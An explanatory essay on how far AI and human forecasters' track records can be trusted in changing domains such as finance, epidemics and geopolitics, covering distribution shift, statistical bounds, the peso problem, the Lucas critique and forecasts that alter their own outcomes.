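# AI Track Records in Changing Domains: Finance, Epidemics and Geopolitics

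## What does it mean for a domain to change under a forecaster?

A forecaster's track record is the scored history of its forecasts. People use track records to decide whom to believe about share prices, epidemics and wars. They now judge AI systems the same way, and these systems reached the level of top human forecasters on some tests in 2026. These fields are nonstationary domains, meaning that the process that produces the outcomes changes over time. A track record from one period may therefore be weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy in the next.

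The grocery delivery company Instacart sends workers called shoppers to collect customers' orders from ordinary stores. It does not control what those stores stock, so it used a machine-learning model to predict whether each item would be on the shelf when the shopper arrived. In mid-March 2020, the metric the company used to judge those predictions fell from 93% to 61%, as Vanian reported in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (2020). The model had learned from weeks of data on normal shopping habits, but households that used to buy toilet paper occasionally were now stockpiling it, along with wipes, eggs and cheese.

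Instacart's engineers retrained the model on fresher data. Vanian puts the new training window at up to ten days. In *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*, Instacart's technology chief describes a cut from 30 days to one week, and sometimes to three days. The engineers also began running the model every hour. A shorter window leaves fewer examples to learn from, and by June the metric had recovered only to about 85%.

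The 93% is somewhat hard to interpret because it seems to track how many items shoppers actually found, which falls when shelves empty as well as when predictions get worse. Instacart later described two problems that arise together in a shock. The model needs many new observations before its probabilities become accurate again, and meanwhile the cut-off that decides which items the app displays is no longer right. Both problems can occur even if the original testing was sound. In *AI Impermanence*, a study of AI assessment based on expert interviews, Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025) use the Instacart drop to ask how long any certificate of an AI system's performance can stay valid.

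### The inference from past to future

For an AI system with a better-than-human record, the case for trust runs as follows:

1. The system did better than people on past cases.
2. Future cases resemble those past cases.
3. So people can rely on the system to do better on future cases.

Careful scoring can establish how well a system forecast past cases. Concluding that it will do as well on future cases depends mostly on whether they resemble the past ones. If the next case comes from a different process, even a million correct forecasts in a row don't establish whether the next will be correct. A longer record makes the estimate of past performance more certain, but it is evidence of resemblance only if it spans changes like the one now under way.

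Philosophers call the general version of this difficulty the problem of induction. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that when we draw conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones, we assume that the unobserved cases resemble the observed ones. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* calls this assumption the Uniformity Principle. Hume held that pure reasoning cannot prove the principle, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. He held that experience cannot prove it either, because any argument from experience already assumes it.

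Hume's doubt applies to everything equally, including whether bread will nourish anyone tomorrow. The worry about forecasters is narrower and more practical. One can grant that nature is uniform in general and still have specific evidence that shopping habits, viruses or alliances have changed before and will change again. (The same premise stands behind trust in a human expert's record.)

### What stays fixed and what moves

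In chess, it is safe to assume that the future will resemble the past. The rules stay the same from year to year, and so does the value of each position under perfect play. Opponents do change, so new fashions in openings bring up unfamiliar positions, and a program's win rate depends on whom it plays. But its developers can generate as many new test games as they like under the rules it will face tomorrow, while developers of a program that forecasts wars can't generate new wars under next year's conditions.

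A process is stationary if its probabilities do not change over time, though its values may vary widely. *ARIMA models*, a chapter of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, uses Google's share price in 2015 as an example. The price was not stationary, because its level shifted over the year, but its daily changes were stationary and looked like random draws from a single distribution. The rule for the price's movement therefore stayed the same in that year's data, which can't show whether it also held in 2016.

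Exchangeability is a stronger condition than stationarity. Cases are exchangeable if their order carries no information, so that past and future cases can stand in for one another. *WATCH* (2025), a paper on monitoring AI systems after deployment, formally defines this to mean that the joint probability of the cases *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ₊₁ is the same under every reordering. A stationary series can fail this condition if, for example, turbulent days in a market tend to follow one another, because shuffling the days would destroy that pattern.

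The value of a track record often depends on whether the forecaster's errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Errors can be exchangeable even if the events themselves are not. For example, a great power might withdraw from a region partway through a series of a hundred scored forecasts about ceasefires there. The errors from before the withdrawal are a fair guide to the later ones if the two sets look alike, but not if the later errors are plainly larger. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and Ramdas, 2022) notes that drift over time breaks exchangeability. The standard numerical guarantees that statisticians derive from past errors then no longer hold.

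It helps to separate the parts of a process that can move. Write *x* for the inputs a forecaster sees and *y* for the outcome. The probability of seeing a given pair is

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*),

where P(*x*) is how often the inputs occur and P(*y* | *x*) is the link from input to outcome. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift, or distribution shift, as any difference in P(*x*, *y*) between the data that trained a system and the data it later meets. The same idea applies to the cases behind a track record. The world need not have changed for a shift to occur. A forecaster whose test contained mostly easy questions will meet a shift as soon as someone poses hard ones, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues accordingly list biased sampling and changing environments as separate causes.

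In covariate shift, P(*x*) changes but P(*y* | *x*) does not. For example, an election forecaster might face a year in which unusually many elections take place in new democracies. If elections there are as predictable as before, the forecaster's overall accuracy will change only because the mix of elections has changed. Someone who knows the forecaster's accuracy for each type of election can calculate the new average by reweighting the old results.

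In concept shift, the link P(*y* | *x*) changes. For example, several of the models behind Australia's COVID-19 forecasts used vaccination data as an input, but vaccines protected people much less than before when the Omicron BA.1 variant arrived. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* (Moss, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason the forecasts failed to anticipate the surge. The same level of vaccination now went with far more infections, so reweighting old cases, which reflected the earlier link, would not have helped.

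Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012) use "concept shift" only for cases where the link between inputs and outcomes changes but the inputs keep their old frequencies. At the time, they considered cases where both change impossible to solve. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) uses a wider definition that covers any change in the link, whether or not the inputs also change. The wider definition suits markets, epidemics and politics better, because a shock in these fields tends to alter both the inputs and the link.

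The two types also differ in how soon forecasters can notice them. Covariate shift is visible in the inputs as they arrive. A change in the link between inputs and outcomes may leave the inputs looking normal, and Gama and colleagues point out that detecting it then usually depends on feedback about how the predictions turned out. Instacart got that feedback within hours, each time a shopper marked an item as found or not found, but a forecast about whether two countries will be at war in five years may get none until the five years are over.

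The types of change can be hard to tell apart even with good data. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts from a widely used AI warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. From three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to three weeks after, the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and this covariate shift alone could explain the higher share. But COVID-19 may also have produced the warning signs of sepsis in patients without the bacterial infections that hospitals' sepsis procedures assume, which would be a change in the link. The study did not measure the alerts' accuracy,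 so it cannot show which types of change occurred.

### Slow change and sudden change

Change also has a tempo. In gradual drift the process moves a little at a time, as when immunity builds up in a population and the same amount of social contact causes fewer infections each week. The damage may be modest for years. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports on a sepsis model built from intensive-care patients of 2008–2010. Per 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019, of whom about 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from its own period. (Two end points cannot show that the decline was smooth, only that it happened.)

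A regime is a stretch of time in which the process stays roughly stable, and a regime change is an abrupt move from one regime to another. The end of the Cold War was a regime change in international politics. Another occurred in markets, where for about two decades shares and bonds had tended to move in opposite directions, so bonds reduced a portfolio's losses when shares fell. *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach* (2026) tracks the correlation between US shares and bonds over rolling 126-day windows. The correlation averaged about −0.11 from 2003 to 2026 but reached +0.52 in 2022, when both fell as the US central bank tightened its policy.

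People can disagree about when a regime ended, even in hindsight. Adrian, Kramer and Malik (2026), in *Stock-Bond Diversification Offers Less Protection From Market Selloffs*, put the turning point around the end of 2019. The Bank for International Settlements, in *The correlation of equity and bond returns* (2023), associates it with the surge in inflation, which came later.

The shares-and-bonds case shows that whether a change counts as covariate or concept shift depends partly on what the forecaster records. According to *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach*, the sign of the correlation depends on the kind of shock: a fall in demand moves shares and bonds in opposite directions, while an inflation shock moves them in the same direction. If a model's inputs include the kind of shock, the relationship between inputs and outcome might therefore stay stable while the inputs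 become unusual, which is covariate shift. Without that input, the relationship itself would reverse, which is concept shift. However, recording "new virus variant" as an input doesn't help when no past case shows what that variant does.

### How to score a forecast

To find out whether any of this has hurt a forecaster, someone has to keep score. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an event that happens counts as 1 and an event that does not counts as 0. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 100 possible border clashes. Each clash that happens costs (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and each that does not costs (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. If 10 clashes happen, the score is

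(10 × 0.81 + 90 × 0.01) / 100 = 0.09.

If the regime then changes so that 40 of the next 100 events happen, and the forecaster still says 10% each time, the score becomes (40 × 0.81 + 60 × 0.01) / 100 = 0.33. Someone who always said 50% would have scored 0.25 in both periods, so the forecaster has gone from much better than a coin toss to worse than one without changing any forecasts.

The coin toss in that comparison is a baseline, a simple forecast that a skilled system must beat. The choice of baseline matters. A clerk who forecast 10% every time, based on the historical frequency of clashes, would also have scored 0.09 in the first period, so the forecaster had shown no more skill than the clerk. For share prices and other series that wander, a common baseline is "no change from the last value", which OTexts derives from the random walk, a model in which each step is unpredictable.

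Baselines also help show whether a forecaster got worse or the domain got harder. If the domain got harder for everyone, an AI's score can worsen while its lead over people may stay the same. A drop in raw accuracy therefore does not refute a claim that the AI forecasts better than people.

Many forecasts give a range instead of a single probability. The basic check for these is coverage, which is how often outcomes fall inside the range. A 95% range should contain 95% of outcomes. Moss and colleagues evaluated about 100,000 Australian predictions of daily case counts up to 28 days ahead. Through the Delta period, almost exactly half of the outcomes fell inside the 50% ranges. Under Omicron BA.1, the ranges were too narrow, and the forecasts first undershot and then overshot the true counts. Coverage improved markedly with later variants. Good coverage alone does not make a forecast useful,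 since a range from zero to the whole population would contain every outcome.

### Three reasons why a good record fades

A system's scores can fall even when its domain has not changed, because its earlier record may have been partly luck. If 1,000 people call the direction of the market for ten months by tossing a coin, about one of them will probably get all ten right, since the chance for each is 1 in 1,024. We should expect that person to get five of the next ten calls right, even if the market has not changed.

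Accuracy may also drop because the earlier test leaked the answers. A backtest replays past data as if the system had been forecasting at the time, and its results are unreliable if later information slips in, a fault known as look-ahead. Language models are especially prone to it. A model whose training text runs to 2025 may seem to forecast the events of 2024 very well because that text describes them. Its accuracy then drops on live questions, whose answers can't be in its training text.

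Only the remaining explanation, that the process itself changed, is nonstationarity. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Evaluators can guard against luck with a longer record and an honest count of how many candidates were considered, and against leakage with a test on events that happened after training ended. Neither fix protects a skilled forecaster when the process changes.

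Researchers can often tell these explanations apart. The cleanest check is to score the unchanged system on fresh cases from the old period that were neither used to choose it nor included in its training data. A system whose record came from luck or leakage should do badly on these cases too, while one with real skill should do well on them and badly only on cases from the new period.

The timing of a decline is a weaker clue. A forecaster picked for a lucky record tends to do worse right after being picked, whatever is happening in the world, whereas a real change in the domain should produce a drop near some datable event and often affects competing forecasters at once. A single bad month is poor evidence of either. Gama and colleagues warn against mistaking a one-off anomaly for drift.

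By these standards Instacart is an easy case. The model scored hundreds of millions of items, so luck had little effect on its measured accuracy. Shoppers in stores supplied the outcomes after the predictions were made, so the model could not have seen the answers in advance. The fall in accuracy also coincided with a pandemic. Most disputed records are harder to interpret. A fund manager with five good years and then two bad ones has far fewer independent results, and some of the early success may have been luck even if the market also changed.

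## How much does a good record prove, and what is lost when the world changes?

Suppose an AI system has answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions about future events and got 900 right. Nobody picked it for its luck, and no answers leaked. If the world stays as it was, Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, puts a number on what this record proves. It limits how far the average of many independent results is likely to stray from its expected value. When each result is 1 (right) or 0 (wrong), the chance that the observed accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by *t* or more is at most

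exp(−2*nt*²),

where *n* is the number of forecasts. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *t* gives

*t* = √(ln 20 / 2*n*) = √(3.00 / 2,000) ≈ 0.039.

Evaluators can therefore state with 95% confidence that the system's true accuracy is at least about 86%. Here, 95% confidence means that evaluators who always calculate the minimum this way will set it too high at most one time in 20.

The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. If 90% of the forecasts are correct, the floor is 78% with 100 forecasts and just under 89% with 10,000. The forecasts must also be independent, and they often overlap. If the 1,000 questions came in 50 clusters of 20, each about a single crisis, and the system got each cluster entirely right or entirely wrong, the record would hold only 50 independent results and the floor would drop to about 73%. If the system was chosen as the best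 of 100 candidates, allowing for the other 99 lowers the floor for 1,000 independent forecasts from 86% to about 84%.

Hoeffding's inequality holds even if some predictions are more likely to be right than others, as long as the results are independent. The 86% is therefore still a valid floor in a changing domain, but only for the system's average accuracy over the period of the record. Expecting the same average accuracy in the future requires the process to be stationary.

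### The cost of a change

Limiting the damage from a change requires measuring its size. The total variation distance between two processes is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if the processes are identical and 1 if they never produce the same cases.

Call the old distribution of cases *P* and the new one *Q*, where a case is an input together with its outcome. Let *A* be the set of cases that the system gets wrong, and assume that its developers leave it unchanged. Its past error rate is then *P*(*A*) and its future error rate is *Q*(*A*). Since *A* is itself an event, its two probabilities can differ by no more than the total variation distance:

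*Q*(*A*) = *P*(*A*) + [*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*)] ≤ *P*(*A*) + TV(*P*, *Q*).

With a past error of 10% and a distance of 0.3, future error is at most 40%. This assumes that the true past error rate was the observed 10%. Hoeffding's inequality could only rule out past error rates above 14%, so the upper bound on future error is 44%. Guaranteed accuracy therefore falls from 86% before the change to 56% after it, compared with 50% for a coin flip on such questions.

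No better bound is possible without further information. Error reaches the full 40% in the worst case, where, in every 100 cases, 30 that the system would have got right are replaced by 30 that it gets wrong. But a change of the same size might do no harm if it only replaces cases the system gets right with others it also gets right.

The same bound applies to Brier scores, which also lie between 0 and 1. In the earlier example of border clashes, the distance between the old and new outcomes was 0.3, so the forecaster's score could rise from 0.09 to at most 0.39. It rose to 0.33.

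The claim that an AI forecasts better than people is more vulnerable to change, because a change can lower the AI's accuracy and raise people's at the same time. The difference between them can move by up to twice the distance, so an AI that leads by ten percentage points is certain to keep some lead only if the distance is below 0.05.

Forecast ranges lose coverage in the same way. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that the loss is at most the total variation distance, but notes that this distance is impractical to estimate without the formulas for both distributions. The bound can also be far too pessimistic. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example where bounds of this type guarantee nothing, while a bound based on Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances, a less demanding comparison of two distributions, supports a range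 with 90% coverage.

Part of the pessimism comes from measuring changes in the whole world when only changes in the forecaster's errors matter. Barber and colleagues prove that it is enough to compare the patterns of errors before and after the change. The distance between those patterns is never larger than the distance between the old and new data, and it is often much smaller when the drift occurs in features that the forecaster ignores. But estimating it still requires knowing or assuming something about errors in the new period.

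### Why nobody can fill in the terms beforehand

The total variation bound lumps together changes in the inputs and changes in the link from input to outcome. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, separate the two for systems that give yes-or-no answers. Leaving aside sampling error, their main bound is

new error ≤ old error + ½*d* + *λ*.

A track record measures the old error. The term *d* compares the old and new inputs, but it counts only differences that could matter to the kind of rule the system might have learned. Any two such rules disagree on some share of the old inputs and some share of the new ones, and *d* is twice the largest possible gap between those two shares. Disagreements matter because two rules may give the same answers on nearly all the old inputs but often disagree on the new ones. The choice between them is then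 important, but the old data offers little basis for making it.

The term *λ* accounts for changes in the link. It is the lowest sum of old-period error and new-period error that any single rule of that kind can achieve. It is small if one rule works well in both periods, and large if the link has changed so much that any rule that fits the old period fails in the new one.

To prove the bound, let *h** be the rule that achieves this lowest total. The system's error in the new period is at most the error of *h** there plus the rate at which the system and *h** disagree there. That rate is at most ½*d* higher than in the old period. In the old period, the two disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

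If the inputs look exactly as before but the outcome flips for 30% of them, *d* is 0. Any rule is wrong on each flipped input either before or after the change, so *λ* is at least 0.3. With an old error of 10%, the bound is again 40% or more, and no amount of data on the new inputs alone would have revealed the change.

Only one of the two new terms, *d*, can be estimated without outcomes. Ben-David and colleagues do this by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it does badly, rules of that kind cannot reliably distinguish the inputs. Even this is impossible until inputs from the new regime arrive. Estimating *λ* also takes outcomes from the new regime. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those outcomes would not need to adapt the old system. With that many outcomes, the old system could be scored on the new cases, and Hoeffding's inequality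 would apply again.

Ben-David and colleagues trained programs to judge whether Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics or kitchenware were positive, then tested them on reviews of clothing. They left *λ* out, reasoning that people praise different products in much the same words. Programs trained on more distant product types made more errors, as the theory predicts. But for books and DVDs the estimated distance alone was well above ½, so the formula helped rank the sources but gave no useful numerical guarantee. This was also a favourable case, because there was good reason to think that the link had stayed the same, whereas a war or a new virus variant is a reason to think it has changed.

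A better algorithm cannot make up for missing outcomes from the new period. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that without those outcomes, success requires both similar inputs and a rule that works in both periods. Both conditions are still necessary under covariate shift, where the link between inputs and outcomes stays the same. They also show that reweighting the old training data to match the new inputs can greatly help in one problem and do great damage in another, even though all the data available beforehand look identical. A popular approach for neural networks converts old and new inputs into a common internal representation. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a simple counterexample in which the conversion works as intended and error on the old data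 is low, yet the system can still fail because the link has changed.

### Regimes are the sample

If the main danger lies in breaks between regimes, a record's strength depends on how many breaks it contains. If breaks come at random times, once a decade on average, a two-year record has an e^(−0.2) ≈ 82% chance of containing none. A record without a break doesn't test how a system copes with one, whether it holds a hundred forecasts or a million. A record would have to run for 30 years to have a 95% chance of containing at least one break.

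Now take a system that has come through three breaks unharmed. Assume that breaks are alike and independent, and that the system fails at each with probability *p*. It then survives all three with probability (1 − *p*)³. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which three survivals in a row would be only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)³ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63.

Three clean passes are thus compatible with a system that fails at most breaks. The bound falls slowly as the passes accumulate:

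| Breaks survived, with no failures | 95% upper bound on failing at the next | Average wait at one break a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | none |
| 1 | 95% | 10 years |
| 3 | 63% | 30 years |
| 10 | 26% | 100 years |
| 29 | 10% | 290 years |

A best guess would be lower than the 63%. Someone who began by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible would, after three passes, put the chance of failing at the next break at 1 in 5. That is probably a more sensible estimate, but it depends on the starting assumption, and many users would not accept a 1 in 5 risk in a system that sets hospital capacity or manages a pension fund.

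Both calculations also tend to overstate the system's reliability. The next break may be unlike the last three. Developers tend to retire systems that fail, so the systems still in use have better records than the original group as a whole. And if the developers built the system after the breaks occurred, they could have adjusted it until it performed well on them.

Data from more places adds regimes only if the breaks in those places are separate events. The Omicron variant reached most of the world within a few months, so records from 40 countries that winter provide evidence about something closer to one break than to 40.

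### The peso problem

A record can also mislead when the underlying process hasn't changed, because a short record may miss a rare event. Economists call this the peso problem. In the early 1970s Mexico held its peso at a fixed rate to the dollar, but market prices reflected some risk of a devaluation. Anyone who scored those prices as forecasts would have found them wrong year after year, until Mexico devalued in 1976.

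In *Peso problem explanations for term structure anomalies*, Bekaert, Hodrick and Marshall (2001) say a peso problem arises when the frequencies of different states of the world in a sample differ substantially from their true probabilities, and this distorts the conclusions. Samples of the events that matter most in finance, epidemics and geopolitics are prone to this problem. NBER's *Rare Events and Financial Markets* gives wars, pandemics and financial crises as examples of rare disasters, which are hard to learn about because they happen so rarely.

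The problem can make the worse of two forecasters look better. Suppose a currency has a 5% chance of devaluation each year. There is a 60% chance that ten years will pass without one, in which case a forecaster who says 0% every year gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while one who correctly says 5% gets 0.0025. In the long run the second forecaster does better, but only slightly, with an average score of 0.0475 against 0.05. The Brier score counts a missed devaluation as one bad forecast, however much money it costs.

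Costs matter more once a system makes decisions. Take a strategy that gains 1% in 98 months out of 100, on average, and loses 60% in the other two. Its expected return is

0.98 × 1% − 0.02 × 60% = −0.22% a month.

One loss wipes out nearly eight years of the strategy's gains, but the strategy has a 30% chance of going five years without a loss. It would then have 60 profitable months in a row and a total gain of 82%. If 1,000 funds adopted it, about 300 would have that record after five years.

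This record can mislead an analyst who makes no statistical error. After seeing 60 profitable months out of 60, the analyst can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 95% of months are profitable. That is true, since the real figure is 98%, but it is nearly irrelevant to whether the strategy makes money. Hoeffding's inequality can also bound the average return, but the margin grows with the gap between the best and worst possible results. If a 60% loss is possible, the 60 good months show only that the average return is no worse than about −8.6% a month. Even to calculate that bound, the analyst must learn from a source other than the record that a 60% loss is possible.

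Lo (2005), in *The Dynamics of the Hedge Fund Industry*, built such a record by using real market prices to simulate a fund called Capital Decimation Partners from 1992 to 1999. The fund sold put options on the S&P 500 index of US shares, which amounts to selling insurance against a fall of more than about 7%. It gained 2,721%, against 367% for the index, and lost money in only 6 of 96 months. Its Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of return per unit of volatility, was 1.94, against 0.98 for the index. One sign of the risk came in August 1998, when the index fell 8.9% and the fund lost 18.3%, but the fund still ended that year up 87%. Lo also shows that a fund can create the same exposure by buying and selling ordinary shares, so even a full list of its holdings may not reveal the risk.

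On the blog Econbrowser, the economist James Hamilton points out that a fund like this will eventually face a fall large enough to wipe it out. He grants that some strategies of this type may beat the market over the long run, as payment for bearing the risk. But he advises against investing because of a decade of exceptional returns when the strategy behind them is unknown.

Foster and Young (2007) prove in *The Hedge Fund Game* that a manager with no skill can match any series of returns above a benchmark with a probability of at least 1 divided by the total growth relative to that benchmark. For ten years at 10% above the benchmark, that probability is at least 1/1.1¹⁰, or about 39%. Each year the manager sells options for about 9 cents per dollar of payout and invests the proceeds. The options expire worthless at least 91% of the time, which leaves the fund 10% ahead of the benchmark,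 but otherwise the fund loses everything.

Foster and Young add that the manager may sincerely believe in the strategy. An AI system that learns to trade by maximising returns over a calm period might learn a similar strategy without anyone intending it. The later published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their past returns alone.

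The peso problem is also a convenient excuse, because people can defend almost any failed theory or forecast by pointing to a disaster that happened not to occur. Bekaert and colleagues tested one such argument. US interest rates had long contradicted the theory that long-term rates reflect the average of expected short-term rates, and one possible explanation was that investors had reasonably feared very high rates that never came. The five-year rate peaked at 15.9% in the early 1980s, and the researchers calculated that short-term rates above 23% would not have been unusual then. The highest short-term rate in the US data was 16.3%, but Italy, Japan and Australia had all seen rates above 19%.

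The researchers therefore pooled data from seven countries to estimate how often high-rate regimes occur. This considerably weakened the evidence against the theory, but they still had to reject it because the missing events explained only part of its failure.

### What assumptions buy

Further assumptions can restore part of the guarantee, but the case for them has to come from knowledge of the domain.

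One option is to assume that drift is bounded. Suppose the process moves by a total variation distance of at most 0.005 a month, and a system makes 50 forecasts a month and gets 90% right. The monthly distances add up, so cases from a year ago may differ from next month's by up to 0.06. Averaged over the year's cases, drift can make the record misleading by up to 3.3 percentage points. Sampling error adds 5.0, which leaves a floor of about 82% for next month's accuracy. A five-year record reduces sampling error to 2.2 points, but drift can add up to 15.3, so the floor falls to about 73%. The longer record therefore supports a weaker claim, and an evaluator with five years of data would do better to use only about the last year. Instacart faced the same trade-off when it shortened its training window.

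Barber and colleagues prove a similar result for forecast ranges that give recent errors more weight. On data about Australian electricity use, the coverage of standard ranges fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted ranges stayed close to it. Their guarantee is useful only if the weighted total of the distances is small, which the user has to assume. (Systems that keep updating can have a different kind of guarantee, about their average performance over time.) A single abrupt break would exceed the monthly limit, and years of smooth data can't rule one out, so the limit needs outside support, such as a known constraint on how fast the process can change.

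An evaluator can also assume that regimes recur, score each one separately, and use the worst result as a floor. This doesn't require predicting which regime comes next. Suppose the 90% record consists of 900 forecasts in calm periods, with 93% correct, and 100 in turbulent periods, with 63% correct. If the next year is turbulent throughout, the expected accuracy is 63%, and the 95% confidence floor is about 51% because it rests on only 100 forecasts. This guarantee is weak, but unlike the 86% floor, it still holds if turbulence returns.

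The assumption fails if the next regime is new. Bekaert and colleagues relied on a version of it when they treated the interest rates of seven countries as coming from one common distribution. They admitted that this seems a strong assumption, but argued that developed countries face similar technological shocks and have similar political economies. One can dispute that argument, but it is the right type because it gives an economic reason to think that what happened in Italy could happen in the United States.

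The remaining option is to assume that the causal mechanism is stable and only the mix of inputs changes, which is called covariate shift. Barber and colleagues describe an earlier method that reweights the old data so that forecast ranges again contain the true outcome as often as they should. It requires knowing, at least approximately, how much more or less common each type of input has become. Reweighting cannot help with a type of input that never occurred in the old data.

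Making use of stability can also take a lot of data. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions about how the old and new distributions are related, the amount of data a learner needs grows without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of that data can be new inputs without outcomes, which are often much easier to collect.

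For an epidemic model, the stable mechanism might be the chance that a contact between two people passes on the virus. A lockdown changes how many contacts people have, but it doesn't necessarily change that chance, and an epidemiologist can give biological reasons for expecting it to stay the same. The epidemiologist can use the same knowledge to recognize when to stop relying on this assumption. For example, a new variant can change the chance of infection at each contact, however well the model performed under the old one.

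## Why do these domains change, and can forecasts change them?

Some changes in markets, epidemics and politics would happen whatever anyone forecast, while others happen because people act on a forecast.

Some changes come from outside shocks that forecasts play no part in causing. For example, an earthquake that closes a country's ports alters its economy. The pandemic was a shock of this kind for Instacart.

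Evolution also doesn't respond to forecasts, but it is less random than an earthquake. As more people become immune to a virus, variants that can evade their immunity gain an advantage. *Evidence of pandemic fatigue associated with stricter tiered COVID-19 restrictions* (Delussu, Tizzoni and Gauvin, 2022) gives such variants as a reason why restrictions still mattered once effective vaccines existed.

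Governments cause change when they adopt new policies. After new restrictions, case numbers stop following the pattern of earlier weeks. *SL-BiLEM* (2026), a paper on epidemic modelling, points out that this is when officials most need accurate predictions. A change in measurement can have a similar effect even if the number of infections stays the same. The count of confirmed influenza cases depends on how many sick people see a doctor and how many of those patients the doctor tests. *Accounting for Healthcare-Seeking Behaviours and Testing Practices in Real-Time Influenza Forecasts* used survey data to adjust Australian forecasts for both. In 2017 the adjustment greatly improved the forecasts for Brisbane, Melbourne and Sydney but made those for Perth worse.

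Opponents may adapt to a forecaster's methods. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) simulates loan applicants who change the details a bank's model uses, such as their number of open credit lines, without becoming more likely to repay. An army planning an attack could similarly change its troop movements if it learned which ones set off warnings.

People can also respond to a forecast without wanting to mislead anyone. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of later work, gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a road will be clear, after which drivers fill it. Both kinds of response are a particular problem for a successful AI system, because success gives people more reason to study its forecasts and act on them.

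### The Lucas critique

By the early 1970s, large statistical models of the economy were forecasting the next few quarters well, and economists also used them to compare policies that no government had yet tried. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that success at the first task was no evidence of success at the second. His argument, now known as the Lucas critique, runs as follows:

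1. The equations in an economic model summarise people's decisions, such as how much to save or invest.
2. People base these decisions partly on what they expect to happen to incomes, prices and taxes.
3. Policy affects incomes, prices and taxes, so a new policy changes which decisions are best.
4. The equations that fitted the old policy will therefore generally not fit the new one.
5. A model's accuracy under the old policy therefore can't show that it will correctly predict the effects of the new one.

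One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. A firm that expects the credit to last has no reason to hurry, but a firm that expects it to end soon will bring its purchases forward. The standard method treated every credit as permanent. Lucas considered a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one, in an economy where firms already know this pattern. He calculated that each time the government switched the credit on, investment would rise about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. (He thought that the ratio would be somewhat smaller if firms took longer to adjust.)

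His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In a simplified version of his model, firms produce more only when prices rise faster than they expected:

output above trend = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

If people expect 2% inflation, a year with 6% inflation raises output by 2%. An economist with decades of such data would find a reliable relationship between inflation and output, and might advise the government to aim for 6% every year. But once people expect 6%, the extra output disappears. The equation is still true, but the relationship the economist measured has changed.

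Lucas considered this problem only occasionally significant for short-term forecasts, because forecasters kept re-estimating their equations as people's behaviour drifted. He also thought economists could predict responses to a policy that follows a stable rule everyone understands. But he thought no conceivable model could forecast the effects of arbitrary, unannounced policies. That may be too strong for a system with good information about what people currently believe, but such a system would have to show its skill on policy changes, which a record from a period with only one policy doesn't include.

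### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

A trusted forecast can change people's expectations much as a new policy can. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not produce valid forecasts, because any authoritative forecast would change the activity it described. In 1954 Herbert Simon replied that a forecaster can take this effect into account, as did Grunberg and Modigliani in *The Predictability of Social Events*.

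Suppose a city will have 1,000 cases of a disease next week if nobody issues a warning. If the health department publishes a forecast of *F* cases, people take precautions that cut the number by the fraction 0.0005*F*. The outcome is then

cases = 1,000 × (1 − 0.0005*F*) = 1,000 − 0.5*F*.

A forecast of 1,000 leads to only 500 cases, even though it was exactly right about what would have happened without a warning. To find a forecast that comes true after publication, set the number of cases equal to *F*:

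*F* = 1,000 − 0.5*F*, so *F* = 1,000 / 1.5 ≈ 667.

Simon showed that such a forecast must exist if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both on the same scale, the outcome's curve then runs from the left edge to the right edge without a break. It must therefore meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

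The argument fails if the response to the forecast is abrupt. Suppose an outbreak is certain unless schools close, closing them always prevents it, and officials close them whenever the forecast probability of an outbreak is above 50%. No forecast probability is then correct, because an outbreak never follows a forecast above 50% and always follows any other forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that the problem also arises in less artificial settings, and that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

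### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

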